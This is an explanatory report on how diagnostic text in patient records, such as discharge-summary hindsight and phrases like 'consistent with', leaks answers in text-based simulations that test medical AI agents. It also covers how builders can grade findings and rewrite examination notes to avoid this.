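# Findings that give away the diagnosis in text-based patient simulations

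## How a patient record becomes a simulated examination

A text-based patient simulation is a software test of diagnostic skill. An AI system receives a few sentences about a patient, requests more information, and eventually gives a final diagnosis, which the test compares with the diagnosis on file. Because no patient takes part, a request for chest sounds or a scan result returns a description that someone wrote earlier.

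Earlier tests of medical AI mostly presented the whole case at once and asked for the answer. Nori, Daswani and colleagues argue in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) that this format risks overstating competence, because it hides weaknesses such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately. In a simulation, the AI has to decide what to find out next, as a doctor does.

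The *agent* is the AI system being tested. It asks questions, orders tests and makes a final diagnosis. The *simulator* is the software that stores the patient's case and responds to the agent's requests. Some simulators include a *gatekeeper*, a language model that has the case file and selects what to release for each request.

### One request, step by step

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) describes VivaBench, a benchmark in which cases are divided in advance into labelled entries, with examination findings sorted by body system and scans by type. When the agent writes a request such as "listen to the heart", the simulator finds the label that fits it best, either by scoring similarity in meaning, backed up by keyword matching, or by using a language model. It then turns the entry under that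 label, here the heart examination, into a sentence and sends it to the agent. The agent adds this to what it has read so far and chooses its next action.

These steps find text and deliver it. Whether the sentence describes a sound or names a disease depends on whoever wrote the entry.

Simulators differ in how much text a single request releases. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIMIC-CDM, built from the records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal conditions. In it, a request for a physical examination returns the whole examination note. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark on the same pattern, with 10,000 cases and 19 conditions. Its agent must name a specific item, such as the abdomen or a troponin test (a blood test for heart muscle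 damage), and receives only that item. In SDBench, built by Nori's team, a gatekeeper refuses vague requests but has access to the full case file, including the final diagnosis.

An agent will eventually order a test that the real doctors never ran. Under *replay*, the simulator only copies results from the record, so it has to refuse. Hager and colleagues accept this because, they reason, the database holds everything the hospital gathered during the stay, so it must include whatever the diagnosis required. Nori and colleagues also began with refusals but dropped them after pilot sessions, because the reply "Not Available" signalled which requests were off the expected path and discouraged other valid lines of reasoning. When the record lacks a test, their gatekeeper now invents a plausible result that fits the rest of the case, called a *synthetic result*, and gives no sign that it is invented.

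Other teams train a model to invent examination results. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DiagGym, which generates each result from a patient profile that includes the final diagnosis. *ClinVerse* (2026) describes an environment that likewise predicts results for examinations missing from the source record.

VivaBench takes a middle course, returning normal values for standard laboratory tests that a case does not mention and "not available" for other missing investigations. Chiu and colleagues say they chose the "not available" reply to prevent information leakage, though Nori's team abandoned it for a similar reason. An agent can infer something about what the treating doctors suspected from a refusal, because doctors order tests on suspicion. An invented result can also give hints if the model that invents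 it is not neutral.

### Where the cases come from

Most cases come from one of two places. The first is a hospital database, and MIMIC-IV recurs throughout this literature. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of patients treated at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019, with names and other identifying details removed. One release lists 431,231 hospital admissions. The database contains tables of laboratory values, medication orders and billing codes, but its only free-text notes are radiology reports and discharge summaries. Hospital doctors write a discharge summary at the end of a stay to record what happened to the patient and what should happen next.

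The second source is the published case report, in which doctors describe one instructive patient to their colleagues. SDBench uses 304 of these from the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a long-running teaching series on difficult diagnoses. The VivaBench cases that passed physician review come from reports in PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. Some benchmarks, including the one that accompanies DiagGym, use both sources.

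MIMIC-CDM consists of common emergencies such as appendicitis, whereas the conference cases are hard enough that practising physicians solved only 20% of them in SDBench. More importantly for this report, the main narrative in both sources comes from someone who already knew the diagnosis.

### What each writer knew

A hospital record grows over hours or days, and each contributor knows more than the one before. The table gives the usual order, though details vary between hospitals.

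| Part of the record | Who usually writes it | What that person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Triage note | A nurse at the entrance to the emergency department | The patient's complaint, vital signs and pain score; no test results |
| History of present illness | The first physician to interview the patient | The triage note, the patient's account, any referral letter or older records |
| Physical examination | Usually the same physician | The history, and so a short list of suspected causes |
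| Laboratory values | Analysers and laboratory staff | The specimen and the order; for most tests the output is a number with a reference range |
| Imaging report | A radiologist | The images, earlier scans, and the reason the ordering physician gave for the scan |
| Pathology report | A pathologist | The tissue, the clinical question on the request form, often the scan that prompted the biopsy |
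| Hospital course | A ward physician, often a junior one | Every result, and how the patient responded to treatment |
| Discharge diagnosis | The same physician, with a senior colleague's approval | Everything above |

Physicians begin to suspect a diagnosis early. A physician who has just heard a patient describe fainting on the stairs will listen to the chest for some things more than others. A radiology report in MIMIC-IV opens with the indication, the ordering physician's reason for the scan, so the radiologist starts from a colleague's hypothesis. This helps patients, but it means that even a note written in the first hour can contain a conclusion as well as an observation.

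A simulator built on MIMIC-IV also lacks most of the early documents. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, point out that the database has no note written by the emergency physician when the patient arrived. A companion dataset contains triage records (chief complaint, vital signs, pain score, urgency), and about 60% of admissions in their sample had one. The history of present illness and the physical examination come from the discharge summary. The database has no separate pathology notes, so pathology text is available only where the summary repeats it. Most of the apparent sequence of documents in the table therefore comes from one document, the discharge summary.

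A discharge summary often records two physical examinations, one from admission and one from the day the patient went home, and a careless extraction gives the agent both. Schwethelm and colleagues label each finding with its time point so that a benchmark can leave out the later examination. Laboratory data can cause a milder form of this problem. Doctors waiting on a bacterial culture typically receive interim results over several days, but Johnson and colleagues note that the MIMIC-IV table keeps only the final interpretation, so an agent that orders the culture gets the final result immediately.

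The person who writes the discharge summary may not have been present during the first hour. At the hospital described in *A Quality Improvement Approach to Improving Discharge Documentation*, trainees of all levels add to the summary during the stay, a resident (a physician in specialist training) signs it, typically on the day of discharge, and the senior physician can edit it before co-signing. *Enhancing hospital discharge summary writing skills* also describes writing the summary as typically a junior doctor's task. British general practitioners interviewed for *GP perspectives on hospital discharge letters* complained of letters that a junior doctor had compiled from the notes without ever seeing the patient.

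Some sentences in a summary may well date from admission, since doctors copy text forward, but whoever finishes the document decides what stays in it and already knows the diagnosis. *Hindsight* here means information present in a case only because its author knew how the case ended. For example, a woman with abdominal pain mentions on arrival a long drive, a new blood pressure tablet and an ache in her right shoulder. Four days later, surgeons have removed an inflamed gallbladder, a known cause of shoulder pain, and her summary includes the ache but not the drive or the tablet. The summary is accurate, but the agent receives a history with the distractions removed. Schwethelm and colleagues list this among the limits of their own data, noting that summaries may omit "distracting observations, competing hypotheses, and uncertainty present during care".

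Published case reports go through the same selection, and they are also written to teach. One SDBench case opens with a man in Argentina who has fever, respiratory failure, cloudy patches on his chest imaging, and a hematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) of 56.9%. A patient this ill has dozens of blood values measured on the first day, but the opening reports only the hematocrit, and the article was written by people who already knew which values mattered.

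However, some diagnostic statements in an early history are realistic rather than hindsight, because patients may arrive with scans from another clinic or a family doctor's working diagnosis. When Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) checked a simulated patient's conversations in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, they counted work-up from before the visit separately from leaked conclusions. They found such work-up in 31 of 933 conversations, mostly in cases of pancreatic cancer, where a biopsy often precedes the admission. This distinction is harder to make in a discharge summary, which doesn't show which remarks the patient made on arrival and which ones the author added or made more specific later.

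Many benchmarks take the correct diagnosis from billing codes, which professional coders assign after reading the signed notes. An agent that reads an extract of those notes is therefore trying to recover a label that a coder derived from the full version.

### What a score can support

The agent that asked to listen to the heart might receive the case file entry "murmur consistent with aortic stenosis". Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and it produces a murmur, an extra sound between beats that a physician can hear through a stethoscope. The physician who wrote the entry heard the sound and inferred its cause. If the agent submits "aortic stenosis", it scores a point for copying the diagnosis, which is no evidence that it could have made the diagnosis itself. If the entry had instead described the murmur's timing, loudness and location, the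 agent would have had to infer the cause.

Hospital records are full of sentences like this, which include a clinician's interpretation. Such text is the right input for testing an AI system that checks a doctor's reasoning. In this role, which Hager and colleagues call the second reader, the model offers another opinion on evidence a clinician has already gathered. A score on such a test does not support a claim that the agent can work unsupervised, because then no clinician would have listened to the heart and decided what the murmur means.

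Researchers do use scores to support or reject that larger claim. Hager and colleagues tested language models as autonomous decision-makers and found them unfit, with the three models that could complete the task averaging between 45.5% and 54.9%. Leaked conclusions in the text would only strengthen that finding, since the models failed even with the help. But leaks could inflate a favourable result. Ferber and colleagues report that their agent, MIRA, reached 87.8% on 311 simulated MIMIC-IV cases, against 78.1% for four board-certified physicians, and they present it as an autonomous agent at or above physician level. The simulated patient in their study answers from the history of present illness extracted from retrospective notes.

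The physicians in that study worked from the same simulated cases under the same conditions as MIRA, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the 87.8% itself. It could still be skewed, because a language model may pick up on wording that a physician would skim past. Ferber and colleagues write that safety and generalization still need prospective studies in real hospitals. Zhu and colleagues partly measured how much retrospective text can raise a score, finding that four language models averaged 25.4% on a reconstruction of what the record held at arrival and 45.3% on the discharge-summary history of the same patients. They treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because some of the extra detail could have come from the patient at the bedside.

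## Deciding what counts as interpretation

"Murmur consistent with aortic stenosis" is easy to classify as interpretation because it names a disease. "Crackles at both lung bases", "positive Murphy's sign" and "ischaemic changes" are harder to classify. They all contain some of the writer's judgement, and anyone editing a case has to decide how much of it to leave in.

A *raw observation* describes what someone saw, heard, felt or measured, without naming a disease as its cause. An *interpretive finding* also includes the clinician's conclusion about the cause. Chart entries range from one to the other, so a scale with several levels is more useful than a yes-or-no label.

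### One electrocardiogram at six levels

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a set of traces called leads, each showing it from a different angle. The ST segment is the short stretch of the trace after the main spike of each heartbeat, and it is normally level with the baseline. When a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart muscle, the ST segment typically rises in the leads that face the affected wall of the heart. If the blockage lasts, it causes a myocardial infarction, or heart attack, in which heart muscle dies.

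The table describes a single tracing at six levels. The levels are a working scale, not a published standard.

| Level | The tracing, as a simulator could report it | What a reader must know to write this |
|---|---|---|
| Signal or measurement | ST segment 2 mm above baseline in lead II, 3 mm in III, 2.5 mm in aVF; 1 mm below baseline in I, 2 mm in aVL | Where the segment starts, where the baseline lies, how the paper is calibrated |
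| Described feature | ST elevation in II, III and aVF; ST depression in I and aVL | How large a shift counts as abnormal, commonly 1 mm in these leads |
| Named sign | Inferior ST elevation with reciprocal depression | That II, III and aVF face the lower wall of the heart, and that leads facing the other way show a mirror image |
| Named pattern | Acute inferior injury pattern | That this combination usually comes from muscle starved of blood, and how other causes of ST elevation differ |
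| Hedged diagnosis | Consistent with inferior myocardial infarction | How likely the alternatives are in this patient, such as an inflamed heart lining or an old scar |
| Stated diagnosis | Inferior myocardial infarction | Evidence from outside the tracing, usually a changing troponin level in the blood |

Each step up the scale removes a task from the agent. An agent that receives the measurements has to decide that the shifts are abnormal, work out which wall of the heart they point to, and weigh the possible causes. An agent that receives "acute inferior injury pattern" needs to know little more than that cardiologists use this phrase for heart attacks. Both agents may answer "inferior myocardial infarction" and receive the same credit.

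Unlike the others, the last step requires more than skill with ECGs. Doctors define infarction as the death of heart muscle and confirm it with blood tests. A physician who writes "inferior myocardial infarction" under a tracing has either gone beyond the evidence or used information from elsewhere.

Measurements, described features and named signs are raw observations under the definition above, while hedged and stated diagnoses are interpretive findings. Named patterns are borderline. "Injury pattern" refers to a process in the muscle, but a builder should treat "infarct pattern" as a diagnosis because it names the disease.

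Some builders classify by section of the record instead. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides 1,238 questions from an American medical licensing exam into steps that follow the order of a hospital record. It defines the physical examination as "objective findings" and imaging results as "interpretative findings". These labels describe the typical section reasonably well but fail for individual sentences, so builders have to assign the level sentence by sentence. Under the *ASCENT* labels, the murmur entry would count as objective because it comes from a physical examination, and "a 4 cm mass in the head of the pancreas" would count as interpretative because a radiologist wrote it.

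### Interpreted and decisive are separate properties

How much interpretation a finding contains is separate from how strongly it points to one diagnosis. Reviewers looking for leaks often confuse the two and flag any result that makes the diagnosis obvious. A *decisive finding* is a raw observation that settles the diagnosis by itself. Interpreted text can also settle a diagnosis, but it can be attached to an observation that settles nothing.

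| | Settles the diagnosis | Leaves several diagnoses open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | The bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* grows from the spinal fluid | Heart rate of 104 beats per minute |
| Interpreted | Biopsy report: "adenocarcinoma of the pancreas" | "Ankle swelling consistent with heart failure" |

The spinal fluid culture is fair evidence, even though it settles the diagnosis. To get it, the agent had to suspect an infection around the brain, order a lumbar puncture, and then know what bacteria in a normally sterile fluid mean. A doctor on the ward would receive the same sentence from the laboratory. The result is no longer fair if the simulator gives it without a specific request, for instance in reply to a request for "any available tests", because the agent then gets the answer without having suspected an infection.

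The ankle swelling is much weaker evidence, but it is the worse leak. Ankles swell because of heart failure, kidney disease, faulty veins, some blood pressure tablets and long flights. Suppose that one in five patients like this one has heart failure, and that swelling is twice as common in patients with heart failure as in those without it. The swelling then raises the odds of heart failure from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%. If the agent reads "consistent with heart failure" as its author probably meant it, the probability goes above 90%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how most of the increase can come from the physician's conclusion rather than the swelling itself.

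A reviewer can check an entry for interpretation by deleting any diagnosis it states and asking what the rest would support. The culture result passes because it contains no diagnosis to delete. The heart rate also passes, and it helps the agent only a little. When the diagnosis is deleted from the ankle entry, the remaining findings support five possibilities instead of one confident answer.

A biopsy report is hard to classify because it is a pathologist's opinion and also exactly what the treating doctor would receive. Published leak rules differ on how to handle it.

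### Two published rules applied to the same phrases

An *explicit leak* is text that states the diagnosis, or a synonym or abbreviation of it, with or without a hedge. An *implicit cue* points to the diagnosis without naming it, for example through the choice of details or tests. Published rules mainly cover explicit leaks, which are easier to define.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, built a benchmark from 8,067 radiology teaching cases. The model under test reads a short clinical history, looks at the images and picks one of five diagnoses. To make sure that the history did not contain the answer, the team had a language model search it for any of the five options and grade what it found:

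- The top grade is for the exact name of the diagnosis, including phrases such as "biopsy-proven X".
- The middle grade is for a synonym, an abbreviation or an eponym, such as "MI" for myocardial infarction.
- The lowest grade is for mentions that the instructions class as uncertain, including "rule out X", "suspected X" and "consistent with X".

Symptoms, signs, laboratory patterns and imaging descriptors that "merely SUGGEST a diagnosis" are exempt. The team removed 137 cases on this basis.

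*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is more permissive. Its simulator generates patients from a database of diseases and symptoms, and a language model that knows the disease acts as the examiner and returns test results. Five clinicians reviewed 200 simulated cases for leaks. Their guidelines count an explicit statement of the diagnosis as a leak unless it comes from a test that "naturally contains a diagnostic conclusion", such as a pathology result or a radiology impression (the radiologist's conclusion in an imaging report). By majority vote, the clinicians found no leak in 99.0% of the cases.

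The next table applies both rules to the same phrases. Yao and colleagues wrote their rule for clinical histories, so applying it to examination and test results extends its scope.

| Phrase given to the agent | Rule of Yao and colleagues | Rule of Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "ST elevation in II, III and aVF" | No leak | No leak |
| "Acute inferior injury pattern" | No leak | Probably no leak |
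| "Murmur consistent with aortic stenosis" | Leak, lowest grade | Probably a leak, since listening to a chest is not a test with a built-in conclusion |
| ECG report: "consistent with inferior myocardial infarction" | Leak, lowest grade | Unclear; depends on whether an ECG report naturally includes a conclusion |
| CT report: "Impression: acute appendicitis" | Leak, top grade | No leak |
| Biopsy report: "adenocarcinoma of the pancreas" | Leak, top grade | No leak |
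| "*Neisseria meningitidis* grows from the spinal fluid" | No leak | No leak |

The two teams disagree over the CT and biopsy reports because they wanted to test different things. Yao and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can read images, and a history that names the disease makes the images unnecessary. Tang and colleagues were testing how well a model runs a consultation, including which questions it asks, which tests it orders and how it revises its ideas. A doctor in a consultation receives the radiologist's impression, so there is a serious case for giving it to the model as well.

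Either rule can therefore be right for its own test, but the 99.0% does not support a claim about interpretation. It means that the clinicians found almost no leaks of the type they were asked to count. The figure would be the same even if a radiology impression had given the agent the answer in every one of those cases.

The examiner in ClinDEF has stricter instructions than the reviewers had. Its prompt forbids disease names and requires objective descriptions. One published dialogue shows how hard this is to follow. The correct answer is lens dislocation, and when the agent requests a slit-lamp examination (a look at the eye through a microscope), the examiner replies "Lens edge displaced, partial dislocation".

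The second half of that reply breaks the instruction, but the first half would have been nearly as helpful. Some diagnoses describe anatomy. A displaced lens is a lens dislocation, and a break in a bone is a fracture, so for these conditions the six levels reduce to two or three. Rewording cannot fix this. A builder can keep such cases to test whether the agent orders the right examination, but should not count them as evidence that it can interpret the results.

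The grades Yao and colleagues use also need care, because they rank how openly a text names the diagnosis, which is a poor guide to how much it reveals. The lowest grade includes both "rule out X", which only raises X as a possibility, and "known case of X", which states that the patient has it. Neither rule does much about implicit cues. Even after removing the 137 cases, Yao and colleagues found another 1,074 that four text-only models all answered correctly.

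### What doctors mean by "consistent with"

Taken literally, "consistent with" is a weak claim. A sore knee is consistent with a fracture, gout or a long walk. If doctors used the phrase this way, describing a finding as "consistent with" a diagnosis would give away little, and a simulation's builder could perhaps tolerate it.

Doctors use "consistent with" to mean something close to certainty. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, a consensus on wording for cancer scans, assigns the phrase a probability above 90%, "suggestive of" about 75%, and "possible" about 50%.

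Pathology reports follow a similar convention. Jaber, Ammar and Sughayer (2024), in *Communicating uncertainty in pathology reports*, asked 7 pathologists and 29 other physicians at a cancer centre in Jordan to rate the certainty of nine phrases from 1 to 10. "Consistent with" scored highest in both groups, at 8.83 among the pathologists and 9.38 among the others. The two groups almost completely agreed that they would start treatment based on it.

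This was a small survey at one hospital, and it attached each phrase to a different patient, so the ratings partly reflect the disease. "Cannot exclude" and "cannot rule out" mean the same thing, but most respondents would treat a fungal infection described with "cannot exclude" and would not treat a possible pancreatic cancer described with "cannot rule out". The result for "consistent with" has better support. *Communicating certainty in pathology reports* (Gibson, McKinnon and Bentley, 2022) surveyed several centres and found that respondents agreed most on the meaning of "consistent with" and "diagnostic of".

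The near-synonym "compatible with" causes more trouble. Gibson and colleagues found that it was among the phrases with the weakest agreement. In the Jordanian survey, pathologists rated it 7.83 and the physicians who read their reports rated it 9.06, so the readers took it as more certain than the writers did. *Are We Speaking the Same Language?* found the reverse. Radiologists and emergency physicians agreed on 17 of 18 phrases, but the radiologists gave the exception, "compatible with", a higher probability. Translation complicates this further, since the Portuguese version of the LELEX wording renders "consistent with" as "compatível com".

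Averages also hide a lot of variation between individuals. Bracamonte, Gibson and colleagues found a wide spread within every group of report users they questioned, and *Communication in radiology* describes widely varying rankings at a cancer centre even though the group averages were close. MIT News reports that researchers responded by treating each phrase as a range of probabilities instead of a single percentage. A builder has reason to be wary of a rule such as "allow hedges below 75%", because nobody can say which phrases fall below 75% for a given writer.

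Most of these surveys measured what doctors understand by a phrase, not whether the phrase tends to be right. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* has some evidence on accuracy. Appendicitis was more common among patients whose scan reports expressed more certainty, so hedges contain information about the diagnosis that an agent can use. The study also reclassified reports by their wording alone, and the share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0%, so some of the vagueness came from the language rather than the images.

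In a simulator, a hedged diagnosis should count as a leak, just as a stated one does. The argument is even stronger for text from discharge summaries, because the surveys cover reports that specialists write before the outcome is known, whereas a discharge summary may use "consistent with" for a disease that tests had confirmed by the time it was written.

Phrases expressing diagnostic certainty are common in radiology reports. Radiology Business describes a study of one academic hospital in which 43% of all reports, and 68% of CT reports, contained at least one. Many of these phrases presumably refer to minor findings rather than the patient's main problem, so an automatic search will produce a long list that a person still has to read.

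### The objection that every description is an interpretation

A physician who writes "crackles" has heard short popping sounds as the patient breathed in and decided that they were not a wheeze, a friction rub or the rustle of a gown. Measurements also involve judgement, because someone has to decide where the baseline of an ECG lies. Philosophers of science call observation theory-laden for this reason. Pathology may be the clearest example. *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?* describes the findings themselves as "subjective and interpretative" and as points on a continuous spectrum. One could object that if no text is free of interpretation, the line between raw and interpreted findings is arbitrary, and the simulator might as well release whatever the doctor wrote.

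"Crackles" and "consistent with heart failure" both involve judgement, but of different kinds. "Crackles" classifies a sound and leaves the agent to choose between possible causes, such as heart failure, pneumonia and scarred lungs. "Consistent with heart failure" explains the sound, which was the agent's job.

A simulator's text can contain some judgement, as long as the builder states how much interpretation it includes and applies that level consistently. For example, the builder might state that laboratory results appear as measurements, and that ECGs and examination findings appear as described features. Readers of the score then know which steps the agent performed and which a clinician had already done for it.

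Consistency across cases matters because the level of interpretation affects difficulty. If a benchmark's heart cases mostly contain hedged diagnoses while its abdominal cases mostly contain described features, the agent will look better at cardiology than at surgery because of the note-writers' habits.

Within a case, normal results also need as much detail as abnormal ones, for example "no ST shift in any lead". If the relevant ECG lists leads and millimetres of ST shift while every irrelevant test is reported as "unremarkable", the agent can tell which result the builder worked on.

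A stated level controls how the simulator words a finding, but not which findings the case includes. Choi and colleagues point out that the choice of later tests in exam cases reflects earlier hypotheses, so a list of those tests can be an implicit cue even when every result is a bare number.

For a text-based test, it is usually sensible to describe the features of an ECG, as a doctor would to a colleague over the telephone. The lowest level, the raw signal, can test the wrong skill. A ten-second ECG sampled 500 times a second produces 5,000 numbers per lead, and an agent that fails on those may be bad at signal processing but good at diagnosis.

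Two people can place the same phrase at different levels, especially when it is a named sign or a named pattern. A builder can have two clinicians label a sample of entries independently and publish how often they agreed. Low agreement would mean that the stated level describes what the builder intended more than what the data contain.

### How record standards separate results from conclusions

Designers of health record software faced the same problem because a hospital that receives data from elsewhere needs to know which parts are results and which are opinions. The most widely used standard for exchanging such data is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), published by the standards organisation HL7. Its basic record for a result is called an Observation. Medical Data Models, a library of medical data forms, describes most Observations as pairs of a name and a value, such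 as "potassium" and "6.1 mmol/L".

An Observation has a separate field for the interpretation of its value. HL7's *v3 Code System ObservationInterpretation* (2018) describes the codes for this field as a "rough qualitative interpretation", such as "normal", "abnormal" or "resistant". A third field, the conclusion, belongs to the DiagnosticReport, which groups the Observations from one investigation. For the potassium result, the interpretation would be "high", and the conclusion might be "raised potassium due to kidney failure".

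openEHR, another open specification for health records, makes the division by type of entry. An entry of the OBSERVATION class records what someone measured, saw or heard from the patient. An entry of the EVALUATION class records a clinician's assessment, such as a diagnosis.

A simulator's case file can copy this structure by storing each result's value, interpretation and conclusion in separate fields. The simulator releases the value by default and keeps the conclusion for scoring. On the ECG scale, measurements and described features are values, and hedged and stated diagnoses are conclusions. "Reciprocal depression" and "injury pattern" don't clearly fit any of the fields, so the builder needs a written rule for them.

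ClinDEF does the opposite for numbers. Its examiner may report a result only as "normal", "elevated" or "reduced", so the agent receives the interpretation without the value. This matters little for most blood tests, but it means the agent cannot distinguish a troponin level just above the limit from one a hundred times higher.

Separate fields keep observations and conclusions apart only if the people and programs that fill them in do so. FHIR allows the value of an Observation to be free text, so "murmur consistent with aortic stenosis" is a valid value. HL7's *Genomics Reporting Implementation Guide* puts conclusions in Observations so that they are "not lost among the basic result data", and a filter that removes only DiagnosticReport conclusions would miss them. The discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV have no such fields. The examination is a block of prose, so someone has to read it to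 separate the observations from the conclusions.

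## Rewriting physical examination findings

Physicians write conclusions into their examination notes partly because their training asks them to. Yonts (2026), in a continuing-education course for clinicians, includes among the objectives identifying the likeliest cause of a murmur by listening, and learning to "document the interpretation of a murmur". The interpretation saves time for the next doctor who reads the note. A builder who turns the note into a test case has to take it out again, in five steps:

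1. Split the examination into single findings. "Lungs clear, ankle swelling consistent with heart failure" becomes two findings, and the one about the ankles contains both an observation and a conclusion.
2. Place each part on the scale that runs from measurements to stated diagnoses.
3. Delete every conclusion above the level chosen for the benchmark and replace it with the features the examiner recorded. Keep the conclusion in a separate field for scoring.
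4. Compare the new text with the original, claim by claim. Each feature in the new text needs a source in the note, and each observation in the note should still be there.
5. Show the result to a clinician who does not know the diagnosis, and ask whether a colleague could have written it and which diseases it suggests.

The comparison in step 4 is especially important when a language model does the rewriting. Textbook descriptions of aortic stenosis are common in a model's training data, so if the、text it is given contains "aortic stenosis", it can easily add a slow pulse in the neck that was not found on examination.

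### The murmur, feature by feature

In this invented example of a complete entry, only the last sentence is a conclusion: "Grade 3/6 harsh systolic murmur, crescendo-decrescendo with late peak, loudest at right upper sternal border, radiating to carotids. S2 soft. Carotid pulse weak and slow to rise. Murmur consistent with aortic stenosis."

A healthy heart makes two sounds per beat as its valves close, one when the main chambers start to pump and one when they finish. A systolic murmur is an extra noise between those two sounds. The main alternative to aortic stenosis here is a leaking mitral valve, which separates the two left chambers and should stay shut while the heart pumps.

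| Feature | Text to release | What the agent has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Murmur between the first and second heart sounds | A narrowed aortic valve, a leaking mitral valve and harmless fast blood flow can all cause this |
| Loudest site | Loudest just right of the breastbone, in the second space between the ribs | Noise from the aortic valve is usually loudest here, and noise from a mitral leak near the left nipple |
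| Radiation | Also audible over the carotid arteries in the neck | A mitral leak more often spreads towards the left armpit |
| Grade | Grade 3 of 6 | The murmur is easy to hear, but loudness is a poor guide to how narrow the valve is |
| Shape | Harsh, grows louder and then softer, with a late peak | A mitral leak usually stays equally loud throughout, and a late peak suggests severe narrowing |
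| Second heart sound | Soft | A stiff aortic valve closes quietly |
| Carotid pulse | Weak and slow to rise | A severely narrowed valve slows the blood leaving the heart, whereas a harmless murmur leaves the pulse normal |

Medical schools already mark a student's description of a murmur separately from the diagnosis. In *Training auscultatory skills*, Sverdrup, Jensen and colleagues (2010) had third-year students in Oslo listen to four patients each and write a report. The marking scheme covered abnormal heart sounds; the murmur's timing, loudest point, radiation, grade and quality; and the assumed diagnosis. Most of the points were for the description. A simulation builder can divide an examination entry in the same way.

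Some words that seem only to describe a finding also reveal its cause. The answer key in *Cardiac auscultation skills among junior doctors* pairs aortic stenosis with a "systolic ejection murmur" and aortic regurgitation, a leak of the same valve, with a "diastolic regurgitant murmur". "Regurgitant" means that blood is leaking backwards, so an agent that reads it only has to work out which valve is leaking. "Ejection" gives away less, but it still describes a mechanism rather than a sound. If the examiner recorded the shape of the murmur, the builder can give that instead of either word.

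Working out the disease from the features can be difficult, at least for beginners. Watsjold, Ilgen and colleagues (2021), in *Do you hear what you see?*, trained 135 first-year medical students on recorded heart sounds and scored features and diagnoses separately. For aortic stenosis, the students got 81% of the features right but only 68% of the diagnoses. A common error was to hear the murmur in the right places but diagnose mitral regurgitation.

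For murmurs, identifying the features correlated only weakly with getting the diagnosis right (0.36 on average). The correlation was much higher (0.83) for normal hearts and extra heart sounds, where the feature is more or less the answer. Rewriting a third heart sound would therefore achieve little if the expected answer is "third heart sound".

However, those students were listening, while the agent reads a written description. "Late-peaking systolic murmur radiating to the carotids" is close to the textbook definition of aortic stenosis, and a capable language model will probably recognise it. The agent now has to infer the diagnosis, but the inference is not hard. The rewrite also achieves nothing if the agent can request the patient's echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) and read the diagnosis there.

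### When the record contains only the conclusion

Often the note just says "murmur consistent with aortic stenosis". Deleting the conclusion leaves the word "murmur", and the builder has four options.

| Option | What the agent receives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as not described | "A murmur is present. The examiner did not describe it." | The agent may lack evidence that the real doctor had |
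| Recover features from another note | The description from a second examination or an earlier admission | The finding may have changed, and the other author may have known the diagnosis |
| Generate typical features | A textbook description of the disease | The patient becomes more typical than the real one |
| Drop the case | Nothing | The remaining cases may no longer represent the original patients |

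Marking the finding as "not described" is the most honest choice. A real doctor reading this would listen to the heart again. The agent cannot repeat the exam, but it can still order an echocardiogram. The label can become a cue if it appears only next to findings that matter, because examiners may skip the description when the cause seems obvious to them. The builder should therefore use the label for every undescribed finding, including irrelevant ones.

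Recovering a missing description works best within a single admission, where the discharge examination may describe a murmur that the admission examination only names. The builder should check what happened between the two examinations, since valve replacement removes the murmur. Hindsight may also have influenced the later description.

Generating features produces a complete and fluent case without the name of the disease, but it also removes the ways in which this patient differed from the textbook. Suppose that five of the features in the murmur table vary between patients, and that each is present in 80% of people with aortic stenosis. If they varied independently, only about a third of patients (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would have all five. The true share would be higher, because several of them tend to occur together in severe disease. A generator that always writes the textbook description gives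 all five to every patient.

Rewriting findings this way removes the unusual features of patients whom doctors find difficult to diagnose. Sibbald and Cavalcanti, in *The biasing effect of clinical history on physical examination diagnostic accuracy*, gave 180 internal medicine residents a short history and then had them examine the heart of a mannequin that reproduces heart sounds. When the findings matched the disease that the history suggested, 75% of the residents made the right diagnosis. When the mannequin had a different disease and merely lacked the expected findings, 2% did. A generator that supplies every expected finding would never produce such a case.

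Generating features from the diagnosis is also circular, because the agent then has to infer the diagnosis from those features. If the generator and the agent are similar language models, the score partly measures how well one can decode the other's output. Builders who generate features anyway should label them as synthetic in the case file and measure how far they drift towards the typical patient.

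Dropping the case avoids inventing evidence, but it may not remove cases at random. Physicians are perhaps more likely to write only the conclusion when the patient arrived with a known diagnosis, so the remaining cases would include a higher proportion of new diagnoses than the hospital saw. This may suit a test of diagnostic skill if the builder reports how many cases were dropped and for which conditions.

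For most benchmarks it makes sense to look first for a description from the same admission, and to use "not described" if there isn't one. Dropping the case is better when the diagnosis depends on the missing features and no test in the record could replace them.

### Named signs

Doctors name many examination findings after the person who described them. To look for Murphy's sign, the examiner presses below the right ribs while the patient breathes in. The sign is positive if pain makes the patient stop inhaling, which suggests an inflamed gallbladder. McBurney's point lies a third of the way from the bony front of the right hip to the navel, and tenderness there suggests appendicitis.

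Some named signs, such as Murphy's sign, count as raw observations, but each name is so closely associated with one condition that an agent can infer the diagnosis without knowing what the examiner did. The case can instead describe the manoeuvre and the response: "When the examiner pressed below the right ribs, the patient stopped breathing in because of pain."

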